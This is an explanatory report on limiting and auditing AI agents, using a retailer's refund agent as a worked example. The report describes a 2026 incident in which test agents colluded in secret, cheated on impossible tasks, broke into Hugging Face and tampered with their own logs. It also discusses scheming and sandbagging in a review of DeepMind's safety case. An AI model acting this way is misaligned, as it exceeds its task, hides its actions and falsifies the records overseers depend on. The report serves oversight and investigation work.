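Permissions and limits allow the retailer to calculate the most it can lose before anyone notices a fault. Suppose the agent can pay up to $200 a claim and handles 400 claims an hour, and a fault makes it pay the maximum every time. If the retailer takes six hours to notice, the agent has paid out

$200 × 400 × 6 = $480,000.

If the payment system also stops the agent from paying more than $20,000 in any hour, the ceiling falls to

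$20,000 × 6 = $120,000.

Some of those payments would be valid, so the true loss would be smaller. The retailer can do this calculation without knowing what the fault is, how likely it is or why it happened.

The cap also limits losses if the first calculation is wrong. That calculation assumed a normal rate of 400 claims an hour, but a gang that discovered the fault could send in thousands of false claims. At 4,000 an hour, the agent could pay out $4.8 million in six hours without the cap, but still no more than $120,000 with it.

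A delay before payment lowers the ceiling again. If the system holds each refund for four hours and the retailer notices the fault after six, only the payments from the first two hours have left, and staff can cancel the rest. In general, if *c* is the limit per claim, *r* the number of claims an hour, *K* the hourly cap, *t* the hours until someone notices and *d* the delay, then

maximum loss = min(*c* × *r*, *K*) × max(0, *t* − *d*).

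The retailer can choose or enforce every value in the formula except *t*, the time to detection. This is usually the least certain value, and at a weekend it may be two days. An automatic stop removes much of this uncertainty. For example, the retailer could have the payment system suspend the agent once it has reached the cap in two consecutive hours.

| Controls in place | Most the agent can pay if someone notices after 6 hours | After 48 hours |
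|---|---|---|
| $200 limit per claim | $480,000 | $3,840,000 |
| Limit and hourly cap of $20,000 | $120,000 | $960,000 |
| Limit, cap and four-hour delay | $40,000 | $880,000 |
| Limit, cap and automatic stop after two hours at the cap | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The cap must leave room for ordinary business. If the average refund is $40 and the agent pays every claim, it spends $16,000 an hour, so a cap of $20,000 will rarely interfere. It might in the week after Christmas, and the retailer would then have to raise the cap for a few days. Someone other than the agent's owner should approve the increase and set an end date for it.

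A spending cap does little to prevent slow losses. If the agent overpays each claim by $5, its spending rises from $16,000 an hour to $18,000, which is still below the cap, so the automatic stop never operates. The retailer loses about $50,000 a day, or $4.5 million in a quarter. Only checking the decisions themselves would reveal such an error.

### Harms that a spending cap misses

The January failure would not have come near the cap. The agent refused valid claims, so the retailer paid out less than usual and customers bore the loss. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC recognises that an AI system can keep running normally in a technical sense while it takes harmful actions. An engineer watching for crashes or delays would have seen nothing wrong that weekend.

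The retailer could let the agent pay claims but not refuse them. The agent would send any claim it flagged as invalid to a clerk, so most of its errors would cost the retailer money, up to a limit the retailer has already accepted. If the agent flags one claim in ten, clerks would have 1,000 to review each day, which is about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. If that is too expensive, ordinary software could handle refusals based on dates, and clerks would review only the rest.

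A spending cap does not limit the harm from false statements either. According to Legal 500, the OCC mentions invented fees, interest rates and policies, and suggests limiting what a system may tell customers automatically and verifying the more important statements. The retailer could require the agent to copy sentences about returns from the policy page instead of writing its own. It could also cap the number of messages the agent sends each hour, which would have helped the American retailer whose bot sent false notices to more than 18,000 customers.

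Caps can apply to records opened, accounts closed and claims refused as easily as to dollars. But one message that reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner may do terrible harm, and an hourly cap would not prevent it. The retailer can guard against this by denying the agent access to addresses it does not need. Caps do not prevent unfair treatment either, because an agent that refuses slightly more claims from people with foreign names can stay within every limit the retailer has set.

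### Delay and staged release

The four-hour hold on refunds works only if somebody checks the refunds during that time, because a customer who is about to receive $200 by mistake has little reason to complain. A delay works better when the action hurts someone who will object. If the retailer emails a customer 48 hours before closing her account and tells her how to reply, she may point out a mistake before it does any damage. An organisation should reserve its longest delays for actions that are hard to reverse and that the person affected would dispute, provided it warns them and reads their replies.

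Staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach. In 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared AI with electronic trading, where computers first supplied information to traders, then assisted them and finally traded by themselves. He wanted banks to move from one stage to the next only when the controls were ready and it was clear who was accountable, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

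The retailer could first run the agent on real claims alongside the clerks, with only the clerks' decisions taking effect. Next, the agent could propose decisions for clerks to approve, and later it could decide 1% of claims alone, which is 100 a day. One clerk can recheck all of those in a little over eight hours. After 30 days and 3,000 checks without an error, the retailer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the agent performs badly at this stage, it affects at most 100 customers a day.

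Each new model should go through the same checks. The 2011 banking guidance recommended running an adjusted model alongside the original and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, the guidance warned, it probably needed more work. The retailer can keep the old model on 95% of claims while the new one handles the rest.

Staged release finds faults that are present from the start. It might have missed the January fault, because the agent had paid the same kind of claim correctly until that weekend. An agent that passes every gate between March and September also hasn't been tested over Christmas.

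### Stopping the agent

Someone has to choose the trigger for an automatic stop in advance, and what it counts matters a great deal. Suppose the agent normally refuses 10% of claims, or 40 an hour. Over the January weekend it wrongly refused about 400 of 20,000 claims, which would have raised hourly refusals from 40 to 48. Chance alone often moves the figure that much, so an alarm on hourly refusals would either have stayed silent most of the time or gone off constantly in normal weeks.

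The increase is easier to detect over a full day, when the expected number of refusals rises from 1,000 to 1,200 and chance would rarely add more than about 90. Real refusal rates also vary with the season and the products on sale, so the retailer would need a margin wider than 90. Even so, a daily count would probably have triggered an alert on Saturday night.

The best count is narrower still and covers only claims made between day 31 and day 60 that the agent refused as late. An agent that applies a 60-day window correctly never makes such a refusal. A trigger on these refusals could have stopped the agent within the first hour or two. But the retailer would have had to think of the trigger beforehand, which is easier for written rules than for judgements about photographs.

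The trigger should activate the same switch that the agent's owner can use to cut off its access to payments and messages. Another National Law Review article on the OCC's framework recommends that banks check whether they can suspend an agent, revoke its permissions, save its prompts and activity logs, reverse its actions and carry on by other means. For the refund agent, staff would also need a list of half-finished claims, such as those where it has promised a refund but not yet paid it.

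In October 2026 Reuters reported that American regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents and how they could shut them down. Euro area supervisors wanted banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and one person familiar with the talks said that significant gaps remained at some firms (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). For the retailer, a controlled restart might mean running its agent on 1% of claims, with the approval of someone who did not build it.

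The customers who lost money also need attention. The OCC suggests that after a failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent confirm that the repairs are complete.

### Working without the agent

A stop procedure is useful only if the organisation can manage without the system. If the retailer has no clerks left who can decide claims, its managers may leave a faulty agent running because stopping it would be worse.

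The five reviewers on duty each day can properly judge 480 claims, so without the agent about 9,500 would pile up daily. Ordinary software could settle most claims by comparing dates and prices for unopened goods. If it settled 7,000 a day, the reviewers would face 3,000 and the backlog would grow by 2,520 a day. The retailer could tolerate that for a weekend but not for a month.

The retailer may have to manage without its refund agent for longer than a weekend, because a supplier's model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to faults in the agent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If the refund agent had depended on one of them,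 the retailer would have received 190,000 claims in the 19 days before they were restored. Its software and five clerks would have left nearly 48,000 of those unprocessed.

The withdrawal is a good test for an exit plan because it breaks assumptions such plans often make. A government order can take effect at once, while a plan may count on the months of notice in the supplier's contract. The plan may also assume that a supplier would fail because of financial trouble, which would give some warning. The 2011 banking guidance told banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible and to plan for losing the model, and it did not limit this advice to any one cause.

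| Fallback | What it can handle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Probably most claims | Fails if the supplier itself is unavailable |
| Model from another supplier | Probably most claims | Needs its own instructions and tests, and the same government may restrict it |
| Model on the retailer's own computers | Depends on the model | The retailer has to run and maintain it |
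| Ordinary software | Claims that dates and prices settle | Cannot judge photographs or messages |
| Clerks | Everything, at about 96 claims each a day | Far too few of them |

The order in June covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so switching to an older one was probably the quickest solution for many customers. The refund agent does not need the best model on the market, and a retailer that had kept the previous version tested could have switched within hours. After a hurried move to an untested model, the evidence the retailer had collected about its agent would no longer apply. The fallback model should therefore always handle a small share of real claims, perhaps 2%, which gives the retailer 200 decisions a day to check and shows that the connection still works.

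Clerks are the last resort, and their skill may decline when the AI does most of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

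The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive without the AI, which practice might correct. Whatever the cause, a hospital whose fallback is for doctors to work without AI should measure how well they do so now.

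The skills worth protecting are those needed both to review the AI and to work without it, such as telling from a photograph whether a kettle arrived broken or the customer dropped it. Few shops would suffer if their clerks forgot how to count 60 days on a calendar, since ordinary software does it better. The retailer's reviewers already decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's answer. This measures the agent's errors and keeps the reviewers in practice, but they spend five minutes on each claim and have no queue. Switching the agent off for a few hours each quarter would show whether they can still keep up when thousands of customers are waiting.

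## Which records allow a failure to be reconstructed?

After the retailer has stopped a faulty agent, somebody has to reconstruct the sequence of events, such as which claim arrived, what the agent read and what it then did. Good records can usually settle that sequence. Explaining why the agent acted that way is a separate task, and for an opaque system the records often leave the reason uncertain.

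According to The Decoder, METR similarly separates the facts of an incident at an AI company, such as which models were involved and which safeguards were on, from its root causes, such as a training run that reinforced the bad behaviour. It expects an investigation of both to take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

### One refused refund

Take a single refusal from the bad weekend in January. A customer bought a kettle on 3 December and asked for her money back on Saturday 17 January, which was day 45 of a 60-day window. The agent refused. To reconstruct that decision, the retailer needs these records:

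| Record | What it settles about the kettle |
|---|---|
| Customer's message and order data | Whether the agent had the correct purchase date |
| Version of the returns policy | Whether the text that the agent could read gave 60 days |
| Model version | Whether a supplier changed the model after the week before, when the agent paid identical claims |
| Dated copies of the instructions | When the integrator's example of a 30-day window first appeared |
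| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent opened the policy, and what it asked other software to do |
| Permissions | Whether the agent's account allowed it to refuse a claim without a clerk |
| Approvals | Who approved the Christmas policy and the agent's launch |
| Hand-offs | What text the integrator's software passed to the model, and what came back |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list of eight fields for every action an agent takes. It separates the action the model proposed, the action the software carried out and the effect. Suppose the agent tried to pay the customer for the kettle, but the payment system had reached its hourly cap and rejected the payment. The customer would still get no money, and in a log of outcomes alone the failure would look like the agent's fault.

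With all these records, an auditor might find that the agent opened the 60-day policy at 10:14 on Saturday, that its instructions had contained the 30-day example since Friday evening, and that it refused the claim without a clerk. These findings are enough to pay the customer, find other customers in the same position and decide whom to question, but they don't prove that the example caused the refusal.

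To test that, the retailer can rerun the claim on the same model 100 times with the example in the instructions and 100 times without it. Repeated runs are needed because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the agent refuses the claim 30 times with the example and never without it, the example contributed to the refusals, although the test doesn't show how the model weighed the two numbers. The test depends on exact versions, so a retailer cannot repeat Saturday's conditions if it recorded only "latest model" or if its supplier has since withdrawn the version it used.

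### The agent's own account

An employee could also ask the agent on Monday why it refused the claim. It would probably give a fluent answer, but Observer warns that such after-the-fact explanations can misrepresent what drove the decision. On Monday the model has no memory of Saturday's calculation beyond the text it is given. It infers a likely reason from the record, as an outsider would, and may simply agree with a reason the employee suggests.

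The chain of thought is better evidence because the model wrote it before it acted, though it can be incomplete and newer models write less of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder. Reasoning text varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and a supplier's contract may forbid customers from logging it. A retailer that can lawfully keep the text should probably do so, because it can change the conclusions of an investigation, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in.

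### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the July 2026 break-in. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure. The company had used AI to flag the intrusion and to rebuild the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was responsible.

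OpenAI had received warnings of its own. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using a software repository as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took that copy of the repository offline. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

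OpenAI and Hugging Face both had useful records for days before anyone compared them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert revealed strange activity inside OpenAI, but its staff still saw no connection. They found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

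Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

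The agents' conduct could be reconstructed in some detail. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A scan of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

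The chains of thought changed the account of the agents' motives. According to its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had inferred from the actions it could recover that the agents aimed to steal the test solutions. The transcripts pointed mainly to a different motive. Many agents had impossible tasks and had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked.

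An AI system classified the main motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, since both motives fit the same actions.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their records, and in about 7% of the transcripts the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it.

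The choice of records also affected what the investigators could reconstruct. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for use of the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work.

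Nobody could have read all these records in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, and Sol produced more than a thousand pages. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, they thought they could not have done the investigation in that time without AI.

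When Hugging Face tried to analyse the log of the attack, commercial AI services refused to process it because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own computers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An organisation that expects to analyse logs with AI should therefore test a model for the job before an incident.

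The investigation showed what the agents did and gave good evidence of what they were trying to achieve. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, leaving the root cause to OpenAI.

### The gap between companies

The retailer would face the same difficulty, on a smaller scale, as Hugging Face and OpenAI. Suppose the integrator's software shortens long documents before passing them to the model, and one weekend it drops the page about the Christmas extension. The retailer's log shows that it supplied the 60-day policy, and the developer's log shows that the model responded to the text it received. Both logs are accurate, but neither records that the integrator's software dropped the page.

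*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility to the agents, and the people or organisations behind them, whose actions produced an outcome. Besides logs, it lists reliable identities and ways of linking records as requirements. For the refund agent, every company could attach the same reference number to a claim and record a hash of every document it sends or receives. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if the text changes. If the hash of the returns policy differs between the retailer's log and the developer's, the policy changed on the way, and the companies can discover this without showing each other the text.

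A company that certifies its own actions can sign a false account, as *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) points out. Receipts from the company it dealt with expose some discrepancies, but they don't help if the two collude. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) treats a signed receipt, if somebody has preserved it, as evidence only that a message arrived, not of what the recipient did with the message.

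Companies may also have good reasons not to share more. In the commercial case in *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), confidentiality between the parties determines what a shared record can contain. An integrator that sells the same instructions to a retailer's competitors might not want the retailer to read them. Observer adds the less respectable reason that a record of the hand-off would show who was to blame.

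### Blame from second-hand reports

Without shared records, an investigator may have only the reports that each company files. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated this with a six-company supply chain, from the certification of raw materials to a shop's intake. Each company's AI agent could see only its own information, completed its step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a figure that contradicted earlier ones or a missing document. Another AI model, acting as auditor, then had to name the step where the fault entered.

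The reports contained observations and the agent's own assessment of where the fault had started. Arslan also tested the auditor on the same reports with that assessment removed, and on the original documents. The table shows how often the auditor identified the right step when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini ran the six companies.

| Case | Reports | Reports without the opinion | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
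| No agent had named the true source | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| An agent had named the true source | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| All cases | 26.0% | 35.5% | 63.9% |

When no agent had named the true source of the failure, the auditor's accuracy was far below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five steps, because it followed the agents' wrong suggestions. The suggestions helped when they were right. They were right more often when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the companies, and the auditor then did about as well with the reports (63.2%) as with the original documents (63.3%).

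The auditor also usually accepted the agents' reports. It accused nobody in 7,996 faultless cases where no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm in a faultless chain, the auditor blamed a company in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The companies and faults were invented, and the agents ran on small models that are now old. Arslan had set out to test whether agents that share responsibility report fewer problems as the chain grows, and found no support for it. The result about opinions came from later analysis. But it held with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a second simulation about software suppliers, where removing the opinions helped even more and did no clear harm.

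The retailer should therefore ask its integrator for the original texts and tool calls before asking for an opinion on what went wrong. Incident reports can keep observations and suspected causes in separate fields, so an investigator can form a view before reading anyone else's.

### Logs that nobody can change unnoticed

A company under investigation has a reason to alter its logs. A hash chain makes changes detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the entry recording the refusal of the kettle claim, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and they would have to recompute every later entry to hide the change.

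The company that runs the log can rewrite an old entry and recompute every code after it, so outsiders still have to trust the company if it keeps the chain to itself, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is to send the latest code to someone else at regular intervals. If the company then changes an earlier entry, the recomputed codes will no longer match the one it sent.

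A Merkle tree also lets the retailer prove that one decision is in the log without showing the others. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code remains. For a day's 10,000 decisions, the proof for any one of them contains at most 14 codes of 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only about 3 kilobytes.

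Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods and published the codes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in tests on artificial data. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the codes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each refund claim produced five events, the retailer would each year pay about $420 to publish the codes and store roughly 9 gigabytes of extra data. The blockchain is useful mainly when companies have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits.

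A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete or true, because it protects false entries as well as true ones and cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) therefore argues that an organisation has to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write. In the paper's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of approval. Under the firm's policy only the server's permission counts, so this email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the agent complied.

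The retailer can make the same kind of comparison. Its website counts the claims that arrive and its mail server counts the replies. If 20,000 claims came in over a weekend and the agent's log contains 19,700 decisions, 300 are missing, even if the chain is intact.

### Proof without disclosure

Sometimes a company wants to prove that it followed the rules without handing over its records. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The prover shows that it knows a secret *w* for which

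C(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where C is a calculation, *x* is its public input and *y* is its public result. Suppose a regulator has approved a bank's credit-scoring model and holds a hash of it. The model's internal numbers are the secret *w*, while *x* contains the hash and a borrower's application. C checks that the numbers match the hash and computes the score *y*. The bank can then prove that the approved model produced this borrower's score, and the regulator never sees the model.

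*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI company could do what Volkswagen did when it programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Proofs about real decisions would make it harder for a company to show an auditor one model and use another. But a proof covers only the calculation, so it cannot show that the application was accurate. It also does not show that the model is fair unless someone has designed a proof for that as well.

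The method also takes a lot of computation for large models. One lighter alternative that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe still takes about 22 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, so a refund decision of 200 tokens would take more than an hour. Another provides full proofs for a random sample of requests and ties the rest to a hash chain. Scaramuzza and colleagues think full zero-knowledge proofs are worth the computation when an auditor asks for them. Such proofs could suit a bank that uses a simple scoring model its supplier keeps confidential. The retailer has little use for them, since it can show the regulator the kettle claim itself.

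### European logging duties and privacy

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, a duty that starts in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may eventually do so, but one draft they examined calls for a record of the action without details such as the recipient. Such a log would show that the agent had issued a refund, but not the amount or the card that received it. *AUDITA* (2026) describes another draft, which links hash-chained logs to Article 12 but assumes a single writer and includes no receipts, so it would not close the gap between companies.

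Article 12 does not cover the refund agent, but the retailer still needs good logs in case a court orders it to disclose them.

The main objection to logging everything is privacy. Refund records contain customers' addresses, photographs of their homes and sometimes news of a death in the family. They are attractive to thieves, and data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose encrypting the content, storing it apart from the hash chain and giving each event its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand then receives three keys. The protection is weaker against an authority that can demand the key for a whole batch, because that key opens every event in it.

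The separation also lets the retailer delete a customer's message without breaking the chain, although nobody can then fully reconstruct that decision. The retailer could delete messages and photographs once customers can no longer dispute the outcome. It could keep the dated versions of the policy, the instructions and the model for much longer, because they take up little space and contain almost no personal data. Comparing them would also show what changed between the week when the agent paid claims like the one for the kettle and the weekend when it refused them.

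## Can outside auditors provide the missing assurance?

The retailer can keep complete records of its own part in a refund decision and still know little about the model behind the agent. It cannot see how the developer trained the model, which tests it failed, or whether the developer's staff followed their own safety rules. The developer has good reasons to keep some of this confidential, and the retailer would need experts to interpret the rest. An outside auditor can study confidential material and publish a conclusion that the developer's customers can use, much as financial auditors do for investors.

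### Three kinds of audit

Some auditors examine a company's management system and may certify it against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor checks that the integrator has a procedure for testing instructions and follows it, but does not test every instruction. The integrator could therefore be certified and still sell an agent whose instructions contain the misleading 30-day example.

Other audits test a model or an agent directly by running it on chosen cases and measuring the results. The remaining kind of audit is a review of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer looks for steps that don't follow and claims that go beyond the evidence.

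| Kind of audit | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | The company has sensible procedures and follows them | Whether a particular system decides well |
| Test of a model or agent | This version did well on these cases | Other cases, later versions, and behaviour that the model shows only outside tests |
| Review of a safety case | The conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the evidence is complete and honest, unless the reviewer can check it |

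People use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together, covers more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. A retailer whose supplier offers an "audited" model should therefore ask who audited it and what the audit involved.

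### Outsiders review a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

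Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, working from published documents, including the model card and DeepMind's safety framework. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had no access to internal risk analyses.

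Outside reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so they used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell who would use the model, because DeepMind described the case as covering "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had published it only as research.

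The reviewers then questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents that involved no concealment, and Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. The two cases show that ordinary controls can let through one disastrous change, but they are weaker evidence about a model that has to deceive its overseers repeatedly.

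The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

In about four months of one person's work, the reviewers found real gaps in an argument by DeepMind, a leading developer. But they could not distinguish analysis that DeepMind had never done from analysis it had not published, and they spent much of their time reconstructing what might be missing. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias, and they judged a possible research paper by the standards of a product release. Robin Bloomfield, one of the researchers, helped to develop the review method, so somebody else should test how well it works.

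The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do. A developer that published nothing would have avoided their criticism, so developers may stop publishing voluntarily if it brings them only bad publicity.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so a reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell how much the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

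| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an online service, a few internal documents | Glaring gaps, dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Test logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
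| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | As for level 3, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

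Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. The DeepMind review would probably fall short of that level, since the reviewers ran no tests of their own and saw almost nothing beyond public information.

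Auditors at the first two levels can catch a company's careless errors but probably not fraud, because they still take some of what the company tells them on trust. That may be acceptable for a retailer choosing an AI agent to handle refunds, but a government checking whether a rival country is keeping to a treaty would need the highest level.

The retailer would learn little about refunds even from a level 4 audit. The proposal covers misuse, harmful unintended behaviour, security and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. It leaves out minor harms, such as an invented citation in a book, and wrongly refusing a refund for a kettle would presumably count as minor too.

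### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

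1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that problems are fixed.

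The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before that auditor has examined anything.

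The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, examines the wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that doesn't adopt them wouldn't breach the accord. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

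The accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, adds that it has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm for three weeks of narrow tests while another opened its records for a year, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them. But lawyers and journalists with no such interest have found the same gap, so the criticism does not depend on Desai alone.

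The accord is still better than leaving developers as the only judges of their own safety. For the retailer, the accord's main weakness is that the auditor's report goes to the developer's board, and none of the four layers gives customers a right to read it.

### When audits become a ritual

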